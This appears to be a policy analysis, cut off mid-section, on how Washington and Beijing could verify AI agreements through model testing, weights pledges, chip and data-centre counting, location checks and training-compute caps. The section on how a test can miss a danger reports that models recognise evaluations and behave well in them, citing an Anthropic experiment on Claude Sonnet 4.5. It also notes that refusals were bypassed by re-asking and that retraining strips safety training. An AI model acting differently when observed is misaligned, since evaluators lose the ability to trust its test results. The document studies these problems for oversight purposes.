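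American developers offer more evidence in the first four rows, although weak penalties and redactions make the gap smaller than the volume of their publications suggests. China could close some of the gap without admitting foreigners to its laboratories. Its regulator could publish the results it already collects, and its lawmakers could adopt the whistleblower protections that, according to AI Safety in China, legal scholars included in a draft.

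Whether a model's weights are open matters more to Washington than everything else in the table. If a model can be downloaded, American testers can measure its dangerous abilities themselves, as government testers already have, and would soon expose a misleading model card. They can do less with a model available only through a Chinese company's interface, because the company controls the filters and could change the model without notice. If a developer uses a model only internally, Washington must rely on what the company says, what the regulator chooses to share, and its own intelligence gathering.

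DeepSeek's new policy could make it harder for the US government to examine the Chinese models most likely to worry it. If DeepSeek withholds the weights of an L3 model because the safety margin is too thin, it will have acted responsibly. But American researchers could then test the model only through DeepSeek's own service, with its filters in place, and only if the company offered the model to the public.

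## Common rules for releasing models

The public release of a model is one of the very few steps in AI development that a rival government sees at once. Two possible rules would make use of this visibility. A testing rule would require developers in both countries to run agreed safety evaluations before releasing a frontier model. A weights pledge would commit both countries to stop anyone from publishing the weights of a model above an agreed level of danger. Neither rule exists yet. The closest the governments have come is the exchange of testing methods that Treasury Secretary Bessent announced in November 2026.

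### The exchange of testing methods

In the speech reported by The Straits Times, Bessent spoke only of exchanging best practices, which would not require any developer to test anything. Such an exchange would also need little verification, because each side would know immediately whether it had received something useful.

The exchange would still be worthwhile because the same model can get different scores from different testers. In early July the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) scored Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench. Two weeks later a joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave it 24 per cent on the same benchmark, presumably because the set-up differed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) mentions that maths scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. Differences this small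 could put a model above or below a threshold. The two governments need to agree on the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget that testers will use before they can agree on a limit.

They can share all of that without sharing the test questions. Questions about biological weapons would reveal which steps experts consider hardest, and a developer who had seen them could train a model to pass. Much of the material for an exchange probably exists already. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, the United States and nine other governments share evaluation methods through an international network, of which China is not a member.

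### What each rule would forbid

Suppose the testing rule required developers to run agreed hacking and biology tests and publish the scores by release day. A rival government could run the same tests on the released model and compare the scores, so a developer who invented a low score would risk exposure within weeks. But the rival could not tell whether the developer had run the tests before release, or had run them on the same version of the model.

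Digital fingerprints would partly solve this. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Two weeks before release, the developer could send the other government fingerprints of the weights and of the test report. Once the developer published both files, anyone could confirm that these exact files had existed two weeks earlier. Until then, the fingerprints would reveal nothing about the files' contents. They would not show that the report was honest, though, and they would not help with closed models, whose weights outsiders never get to compare.

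The weights pledge is easier to check because everyone can see when weights are published, and anyone with enough servers can test them. The chance of detection p in the earlier deterrence condition is therefore close to 1, so the penalty for a breach only has to exceed the gain. But detection comes too late to undo the breach. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, block users or withdraw the model. The other government could only prepare for the consequences.

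If the pledge also covered private transfers, those would be very hard to detect. A developer could hand the weights to its country's military or to a friendly government without leaving any public trace. Weights can also leak publicly. In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta had started sharing them with approved researchers. A government could stage a similar leak to evade the pledge, and outsiders could identify the model but not who had leaked it.

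The governments would also have to choose a threshold. Moonshot aims not to publish weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne. Like DeepSeek's tiers, this standard loosens as other companies' models improve. AISI estimated in July that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Under Moonshot's standard, a developer could publish a model with almost any hacking ability after waiting about half a year.

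A fixed threshold would avoid this but would affect the two countries very differently. Some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If the limit were set at the level of those models and the gap stayed the same, which AISI does not predict, open models would have reached it between August and November. Chinese developers would now be withholding weights while American companies sold access to equally capable models.

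Some Chinese developers might accept a strict limit in principle. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, applies the red and yellow lines of the Shanghai framework to open models. It recommends a lower danger threshold for open models than for closed ones, because downloaded copies run without the company's filters. The rules are voluntary, but negotiators could use them as a first draft.

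### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI published five reports on Chinese models between January 2025 and August 2026, by Just Security's count. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. The American models did better on nearly all the benchmarks, and the DeepSeek models were far easier to hijack. CAISI announced the results under a headline about DeepSeek's "shortcomings and risks", and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as proof of American dominance, so Beijing could reasonably have seen the report as marketing.

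The later reports are better models for verification. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks it had committed to in advance, including two private ones. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a public science benchmark, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and Opus 4.6 scored 60. DeepSeek's figures may all have been accurate, and CAISI reproduced one of them, but DeepSeek had chosen tests on which its model looked good. An outside tester with private questions was able to show that.

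CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran them on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. It provided figures for hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards, for which Z.ai had published no results. The model refused most of the openly malicious requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, before Moonshot had published the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the model became available on Moonshot's own service. Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76 per cent for the top American models. K3 gained full control of a target in none of 41 tasks, while the best American models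 did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten runs. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only a small selection of tests.

Moonshot went ahead and published the weights, The Decoder reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). The reaction in Washington may matter more for future cooperation. The Just Security article argues that test results should be the evidence for restricting Chinese models in the United States. If a bad score could lead to a ban, Chinese developers have good reason not to help the testers.

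Politics can also delay the results. According to Just Security, CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

### Chinese tests of American models

Chinese laboratories test American models too. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), written for Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares Chinese models with American ones, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Its hacking test used 32 simulated environments and allowed five attempts at each. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude scored highest at 0.335, followed by GPT-5.2 at 0.280. The best Chinese model, Qwen3-max, scored 0.190.

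It is unclear whether any model got past an up-to-date firewall. According to the text, none did, but in the table of scores, Claude, GPT-5.2 and a Chinese model beat one firewall in three. That one success accounts for about a fifth of Claude's score. Shanghai AI Laboratory could resolve this by publishing the logs.

Grok-4's score of 0.012 is harder to interpret because the model may have been bad at hacking or may have refused to try. CAISI and AISI reduce this problem by testing American models with the companies' outer filters switched off. Chinese testers cannot do this without the companies' help.

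Even ordinary access is uncertain. OpenAI blocked access to its programming interface from China in 2024, and Anthropic barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services in 2025. The Shanghai researchers evidently found a way to use the models, but the American companies could block it.

### What each side can test

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The strongest American models are closed. This gives testers in the two countries very different opportunities:

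| | American testers with an open Chinese model | Chinese testers with a closed American model |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A permanent copy on their own servers | The company's service, while the company allows it |
| Filters | None, unless the testers add them | Those the company applies to the public |
| Retraining | Unrestricted | Only what the company offers, if anything |
| Model's inner workings | Open to study | Hidden |
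| Secrecy of the questions | The developer never sees them | The company can record them |
| Later changes | The copy stays the same | The company can change the model at any time |

A testing rule would therefore give Washington much more assurance than it would give Beijing. Washington could check a Chinese developer's published scores against the model itself, while Beijing could check an American developer's scores only against a filtered version of the model.

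Under the weights pledge, Chinese developers would withhold the weights of their most dangerous models, so Washington could lose some of this advantage, as it might under DeepSeek's new policy. The pledge would still make Americans safer if it kept criminals from getting such a model.

### Testing through a third party

A third party that both governments accept could make access more equal. Singapore's AI safety institute, which belongs to the ten-government network, might be a candidate. Each government would write half the test questions and give them to the institute in confidence. The developer would let the institute use the unreleased model without filters. The institute would run the questions and tell both governments only the scores and the number of refusals. Neither government would see the other's questions or get a copy of the model.

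The institute would attract spies from both sides. If the model stayed on the developer's servers, the developer could read the questions or substitute a weaker model. Confidential computing might hide the questions, provided both sides trusted the hardware. According to NIST, its parent agency, CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying data without being able to copy it. The arrangement would need something similar.

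Z.ai has already used a version of supervised access in its own release process. Tse and colleagues describe how vetted security partners tested its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings before the company widened access and eventually published the weights. Z.ai could invite a foreign institute to be one of those partners. An American institute might face legal trouble because the US government has put Z.ai on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the company. A Singaporean or British institute might find it easier to take part.

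### How a test can miss a danger

Even testers with full access can fail to detect that a model is dangerous, partly because models increasingly recognise tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that this could let dangerous abilities go undetected before release. If a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real situations, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those, testers would see misbehaviour in only 2 per cent of tests.

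Anthropic demonstrated the effect in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to recognising a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. The experiment requires access to a model's inner workings, so American testers could repeat it on an open Chinese model, but Chinese testers could not repeat it on Claude.

Outside testers, like the companies, can also miss an ability by making too few attempts. If Kimi K3's true success rate on the network attack was one in ten, testers who stopped after three runs would have had a 73 per cent chance of seeing no success. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models, because it did not try to improve their performance for each task. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

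Retraining after release is the biggest difficulty for the weights pledge. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training. The model can produce these examples itself, so an attacker does not have to write them. Other researchers tried to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models, but retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples could restore it. Removing hazardous material from the training data before the main training works better, but a user can still supply the same material later.

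CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained-in refusals removed, so its results on safeguards show only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts. A test for the weights pledge would have to measure how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. OpenAI tried this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, by training away their refusals and then training them further on biology and hacking.

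A clean result from outside testers is therefore evidence only about the version they tested and the effort they made. If they had the weights, retrained the model and tried hard, a government could reasonably rely on the result when deciding on that release. If they had only a filtered service, the result shows mainly what an ordinary user could do. Neither result shows that the developer ran its own tests before release, or that it has no stronger model in reserve. A bad result is much stronger evidence, because a single completed attack proves that the model can carry it out.

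### A waiting period before publication

Moonshot's recent releases suggest a rule requiring a minimum wait between offering a model as a service and publishing its weights. Both governments could check compliance without special access. The company put Kimi K3 on its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. It did much the same with K3.1 Pro in October, promising in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to publish the weights by 4 November. Each time, outsiders had about eleven days to use the model before anyone could download it. The British and American testers published their results on K3 in seven days.

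The two governments could require developers to offer a model on their own servers for at least, say, 30 days before releasing its weights. Both dates would be public, so either side could see a breach immediately. Foreign testers could warn of a dangerous ability while the developer could still withhold the weights. To test properly, they would need access to the model without filters and a way to retrain it on the developer's servers.

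This rule would place no burden on closed American models, so China would probably want something in return. The United States could offer 30 days of third-party testing before each major American release. American companies would dislike the delay, particularly when a competitor was about to launch, but without the testing China would be accepting a restriction that hardly affected the United States.

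## Declaring and counting AI chips and data centres

To limit how much AI each country may train, the United States and China would need to know how much each could train today. They could estimate this by exchanging lists of their large data centres, with the number and type of AI chips in each. Because each country would compile its own list, the lists would be useful only to the extent that the other side could check them.

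Neither government has publicly proposed such an exchange. The most detailed plan is in the 2025 draft agreement on preventing superintelligence, which would require monitoring of any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and analysts still use "H100-equivalents" to compare computing capacity. A new US export rule on renting chips to Chinese companies has a threshold of about 760 H100s, by the measure reported in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

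Both thresholds are far below what outsiders can reliably find. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks data centres from public evidence, has trouble finding sites that use less than 100 megawatts, which can power roughly 69,000 H100s. Sixteen H100s need little more than 20 kilowatts and would fit in a cupboard. Small sites matter if developers can link them to train one model. Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, and concluded that the rules would then have to cover small data centres too.

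The obvious breach would be to leave out a site or understate how many chips it holds. Overstating the number could also be a breach. If a later agreement froze both sides at their declared totals, a government that had declared 50,000 chips it did not own could secretly acquire that many and still match its declaration.

### What satellite images show

AI data centres turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands beside the building or on its roof. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its analysts look for this equipment along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, a combination that warehouses and factories lack. Chinese operators often enclose the substation in a building, but the cables coming out are still visible.

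To find a site, analysts usually start from a news report or a company statement. They knew only that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched free satellite images for newly cleared land. They then recognised the buildings from an Amazon site in Indiana. From there, they estimate the number of chips in four steps:

1. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. Specifications for hundreds of commercial products then give an estimate of how much heat the units can remove.
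2. They subtract an allowance for heat from lights and power supplies. This leaves the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment.
3. Unless they already know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.
4. They divide the IT power by what one chip needs, including its share of the server and network. For an H100 this comes to about 1.45 kilowatts.

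The first step, estimating cooling capacity, can be very accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The figure in a permit document was almost identical.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's Horinger campus in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. The largest known in the world is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceX's AI business. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*, and from its newer totals for the Memphis site.

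| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 1,246 MW |
| Capacity in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,475,000 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | About 480 | About 1,180 |
| Likely chips | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | Nvidia B200 and B300 |

Satellite images also show roughly when each building began operating. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan shows up as a coloured smear in the image. In March 2026, Horinger's Building 4 had cooling towers but no visible vapour, and a crane stood over it. By 12 May its fans were turning and cars were parked outside. Building 5 was running by 18 August, which raised the estimate for the whole campus from 41,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000.

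At Colossus 2, analysts could compare their estimate with the company's figures. In September 2025 they counted 121 chillers, enough for about 200 megawatts. SpaceX later reported in its stock-market filing that the first group of chips comprised about 110,000 processors and used 210 megawatts. Beijing can check an American declaration against such filings, as well as building permits and Elon Musk's posts. Washington has fewer such sources for Horinger, but a local government notice showed that Building 2 had passed its completion checks around 23 September.

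Cooling capacity could in principle be double or half the model's figure. Epoch AI's estimates of IT power have been between 77 and 118 per cent of figures from other evidence, but this range makes the model look more accurate than it is, because the analysts also used those figures to adjust it. They found that four in five estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which is a better guide to the error. For Horinger, this gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts, or about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents.

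This range still assumes that the analysts have identified the equipment correctly. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Satellites cannot show whether a server rack is empty, so the analysts also assume that about 76 per cent of the racks at Horinger are in use, a figure reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the same buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

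The type of chip matters even more. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger's computing capacity at roughly 7 per cent of Colossus 2's, and the latest figures lower this to about 5.5 per cent. Horinger's share is this low, even though it has nearly 14 per cent of Colossus 2's electrical power, because Huawei's chips do less work per watt. If Huawei had instead filled the buildings with smuggled Nvidia chips as efficient as Colossus 2's, Horinger would look the same from above but have the capacity of about 200,000 H100s.

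Some of these errors would partly cancel out in a national total. If 20 similar sites each had an independent error of this size, the estimate for all 20 would be within about 8 per cent of the truth four times in five. But a wrong assumption about Huawei's chips or China's empty racks would skew the estimate for every site in the same direction, and adding more sites would not reduce that error.

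### Electricity, purchases and informants

Governments have evidence besides photographs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists infrared images, electricity data, customs records, financial transactions and informants, and describes a way to evade each. A government could build a data centre underground or inside a power station, or pump its heat into a large body of water. It could buy chips through shell companies or make them domestically. But each precaution costs money and involves more people who might talk, and it would be hard to maintain all the precautions at a site the size of Colossus 2.

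Hiding a medium-sized site may need no special effort. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power. Epoch AI's database covers an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent.

China's data centres are particularly hard to count. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. It counts more than 1,000 facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts, including ordinary data centres as well as those for AI. The average facility therefore uses at most about 24 megawatts, well below the size that outsiders can easily find. American intelligence agencies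 have better images and may have sources inside some of the companies involved, but public estimates cannot include what they know.

Even a perfect count of buildings, with electricity data for each one, would not show what the chips are doing. Colossus 2 has at least three users: SpaceX's AI business, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. At many sites, Epoch AI does not know who the users are or how much capacity each one rents. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state can learn the broad shape of another's investments from outside, but cannot reliably learn the details of its computing. Identifying the workload requires the kinds of access needed to verify a limit on training compute.

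### Counting chips instead of buildings

Chip accounting approaches the problem from the supply side. Instead of looking for every data centre, the rival works out how many chips the country should have:

chips that should exist = earlier stock + production + imports − exports − losses

It then compares the result with the number declared. If the country has declared far fewer, it may be hiding some. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes, generously, that the rival knows three of the five items exactly.

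| Item | Chips | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stock | 400,000 | None |
| Plus domestic production | 350,000 | 35,000 |
| Plus imports | 300,000 | None |
| Minus exports | 20,000 | None |
| Minus chips broken or scrapped | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Chips that should exist | 1,000,000 | 50,000 |

An error of 10 per cent in production and 50 per cent in losses becomes an error of 5 per cent in the total. If the country declares 960,000 chips, the rival cannot tell whether the missing 40,000 are in a secret data centre or never existed.

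A 5 per cent error in a count of one million chips could leave 50,000 unaccounted for, enough for an important training run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 50,000 of them perform 2 × 10¹⁹ and would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. If the chips were H100s, they would need about 73 megawatts, so even a single site holding all of them would be smaller than the sites Epoch AI finds easily. For the same run to take a full year, the rival would need to account for all but about 8,000 chips, an error of 0.8 per cent.

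Even small reported losses deserve attention. Chips fail and operators replace old ones, but a government could also report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere. Serial numbers would help, particularly if both sides kept a register of every chip from the factory onwards. Without inspectors, a photograph of a crushed circuit board would be weak evidence that a particular chip no longer works.

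The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as one chip, because otherwise an honest declaration could be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" containing two B200 processors, but people in the industry often count each B200 as a GB200. Epoch AI evidently read the 110,000 "GB200 processors" in SpaceX's filing as single B200s. If SpaceX had meant superchips, the same number would have represented twice the computing power.

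### Smuggled, rented and home-made chips

Smuggling makes the import figure unreliable. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that smugglers indisputably divert AI chips to China but that the exact volume is unknown. Individual cases suggest the scale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions a deal that sent more than 8,000 chips worth $300 million to Russia, or about $37,500 each. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites a Chinese ring with $2.5 billion in sales. At the same price per chip, those sales would be about 67,000 chips, more than the error in the example above.

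Chinese officials may not know the true number either, since people who buy smuggled chips have little reason to report them. An honest declaration would also give American prosecutors a list of places to investigate. Washington could reduce this problem by accepting a figure for each site without asking where the chips came from, or by promising not to prosecute based on the declaration. American politicians who want stricter enforcement would probably object to both.

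Rented chips raise the question of which country should declare them. Suppose a Singaporean company owns a data centre in Malaysia, fills it with American chips and rents them to a developer in Beijing. A list of chips on Chinese soil would leave them out, as would a list of chips that Chinese companies own. China would have to declare them only under a rule based on who uses the chips, and users can change from one week to the next.

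Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimated that the computing capacity installed in the United States in 2027 would be twelve times all the capacity available to Chinese firms, rather than six times, if Washington stopped smuggling, controlled overseas rental and withdrew licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. This implies that roughly half of the capacity available to Chinese firms would otherwise come through those three channels. A declaration limited to Chinese-made chips inside China could therefore be accurate and still omit about half of that capacity.

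The export rule of 19 November should make rentals easier to see. A data centre anywhere in the world that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing above the threshold now needs a US licence for the advanced chips it uses. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. Licence applications will give Washington records it did not have before. Evasion is still possible. Four days after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm under investigation for supplying American computing to Chinese customers.

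China's own chip production is a smaller source of error today but will become a larger one. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing capacity as Nvidia. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Each chip needs a fixed amount, so outsiders who know the memory supply can estimate the maximum number of chips Huawei could have finished. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. More of the supply chain will then be inside China, where it won't appear in foreign companies' sales records or customs data.

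If American export controls stopped legal chip sales to China, they would remove one source of chips from the count. But they would also push Chinese developers towards smuggled and domestically made chips, the two supplies that outsiders are worst at counting.

### Checking a chip's location by timing

Both sides could rely less on sales records if they could verify where chips are. Most specialists favour measuring how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it, digitally signed with a secret key that only that chip holds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. Repeating the test from other servers narrows the area.

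Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a signal in fibre takes at least 26 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds therefore cannot be in Shenzhen. A smuggler can make the chip appear farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make the signal travel faster. This is why IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes timing as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

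Timing tests are precise enough for most export controls, which usually depend on which country a chip is in. They are not precise enough at some borders, such as the narrow strait between Singapore and Johor in Malaysia, which has several large data centres. Checking chip declarations would require far more precision, because the two governments would want to know which building a chip was in. A timing test might confirm that a chip was in Inner Mongolia without showing whether it was at Horinger or at an undeclared site an hour's drive away.

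Timing has other weaknesses. A chip with no outside connection cannot reply, and its silence might mean that it is faulty, on a secure network or has been moved. Someone who copied a chip's secret key could reply on its behalf from another place. Even a correct location does not identify the user. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues. CSET still rates timing as the most practical method if physical inspections follow up its leads. Two governments that admit no inspectors could not follow up those leads on site.

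### The Chip Security Act and the H20 dispute

The US Congress is close to making some form of location check compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (Legis1). On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding it and related bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). A day later, Faisal reported that House and Senate leaders had already agreed and that the text could appear within days (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The act had not become law as of 5 December.

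The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to impose a "chip security mechanism", which could be periodic audits rather than timing tests. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when an audit is due can move chips beforehand, and argues that visits should be random or at very short notice.

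Nvidia seems able to do what the bill asks. In December 2025 it described optional software that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. Customers install it themselves, so a smuggler could avoid detection by leaving it out. The US Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster the company could meet them. Foster's account is the only evidence for this, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

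Chinese acceptance is much less likely. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to control a device or take data from it) in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or remote off-switches, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. Chinese authorities still discouraged companies from buying the H20 in the following weeks.

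The suspicion was not absurd, though China may have wanted a pretext for steering buyers towards Huawei. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips, a story repeated in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices were not built into the chips, and the authorities were looking for smugglers, but a Chinese security official might still conclude that Washington would use any access it had. When senators moved in July 2026 to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the defence bill, Beijing denounced the plan (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

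The bill would also give China nothing in return. The committee's version applies to chips that American companies send abroad, so it would not help Beijing count the chips in Memphis. CSET's proposal has a similar limitation as a treaty model, because the US Commerce Department would have to approve the independent operator of its timing servers. That makes sense for enforcing American law, but Washington would never let a company approved by China's commerce ministry track the chips in American data centres, and it should expect Beijing to refuse the equivalent arrangement.

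A check that both governments could accept would have to apply equally to both. Each country's manufacturers could build the same timing test into their own chips from a published design, and engineers from the other country could take apart samples bought on the open market. This would take years and would miss most of the chips already in use. The two countries could exchange lists of data centres much sooner, starting with those above 100 megawatts. Commercial satellites already photograph these sites, so listing them would reveal little, and each side could compare the other's figures with its own estimates.

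## A limit on training compute

A limit on training compute caps the operations that a developer may use to train any one model. A list of chips shows how much training a country could do, but to verify the limit, a rival would also need to know what the chips were used for. Although Washington and Beijing do not appear to have discussed such a cap, several laws already set thresholds in the same unit, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which is no longer in force, set a threshold of 10²⁶, and California's SB 53 uses the same one.

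Developers may cross these thresholds if they accept extra duties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an outright ban on using more than 10²⁴ operations for a model's main training or more than 10²³ for later fine-tuning.

### How soon could a developer exceed the cap?

If the cap were, for example, 10²⁶ operations, 10,000 H100-class chips would reach it in about 289 days and 100,000 chips in about 29, at the rate used earlier of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip. Based on Epoch AI's capacity estimates, Huawei's Horinger campus would need around 36 days, and Colossus 2 in Memphis would need two days if the whole site could work on one model.

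Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵, according to Rahman. DeepSeek reported 3.3 × 10²⁴ for its V3 model. Figures for the strongest models of late 2026 are harder to find. Spending on frontier training has grown about 3.5-fold a year, so a successor to GPT-5 one year later would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations even if chips had not become cheaper. A cap of 10²⁶ would therefore probably fall below the current frontier. It would also constrain the United States more than China, because the United States could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train larger models.

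The cap would have to specify a number format, because an H100 works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The count would also have to include all the training a model ever receives. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the cap, rename the model and continue training it.

### Shavit's proposal of 2023

Much of the later work on checking such a cap builds on Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* The proposal works as follows:

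1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly interrupts its work and copies the piece of the model then in its memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps its hash, or digital fingerprint.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts that explain them. Both sides then repeat parts of the training to confirm that the transcript really produces the recorded piece.
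4. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that an owner cannot leave some out.

A genuine transcript shows how many operations the run used. A false transcript should be very hard to make, because it would have to produce exactly the millions or billions of numbers in the recorded piece.

Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of a country's chips. Suppose a run reached twice a threshold of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, and inspectors wanted a 90 per cent chance of catching it within a month of its end. By Shavit's calculation, they would have to examine about 60 chips a year in a country with 100,000, or about 6,000 in a country with ten million. Shavit also estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for much smaller runs, of around 10²⁵ operations, across the world, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

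The inspectors could examine the chips without entering a data centre. The owner could take out the selected servers, remove sensitive parts such as storage drives and send the rest to a neutral site. The physical examination is necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can eventually defeat its built-in protections. Most such tampering damages the chip in ways an examination would reveal.

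The main weakness is that many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. The chip maker also has to write the logging software honestly, and a rival might doubt that it has if the maker and the chips' owner answer to the same government.

### Whose chips would both sides trust?

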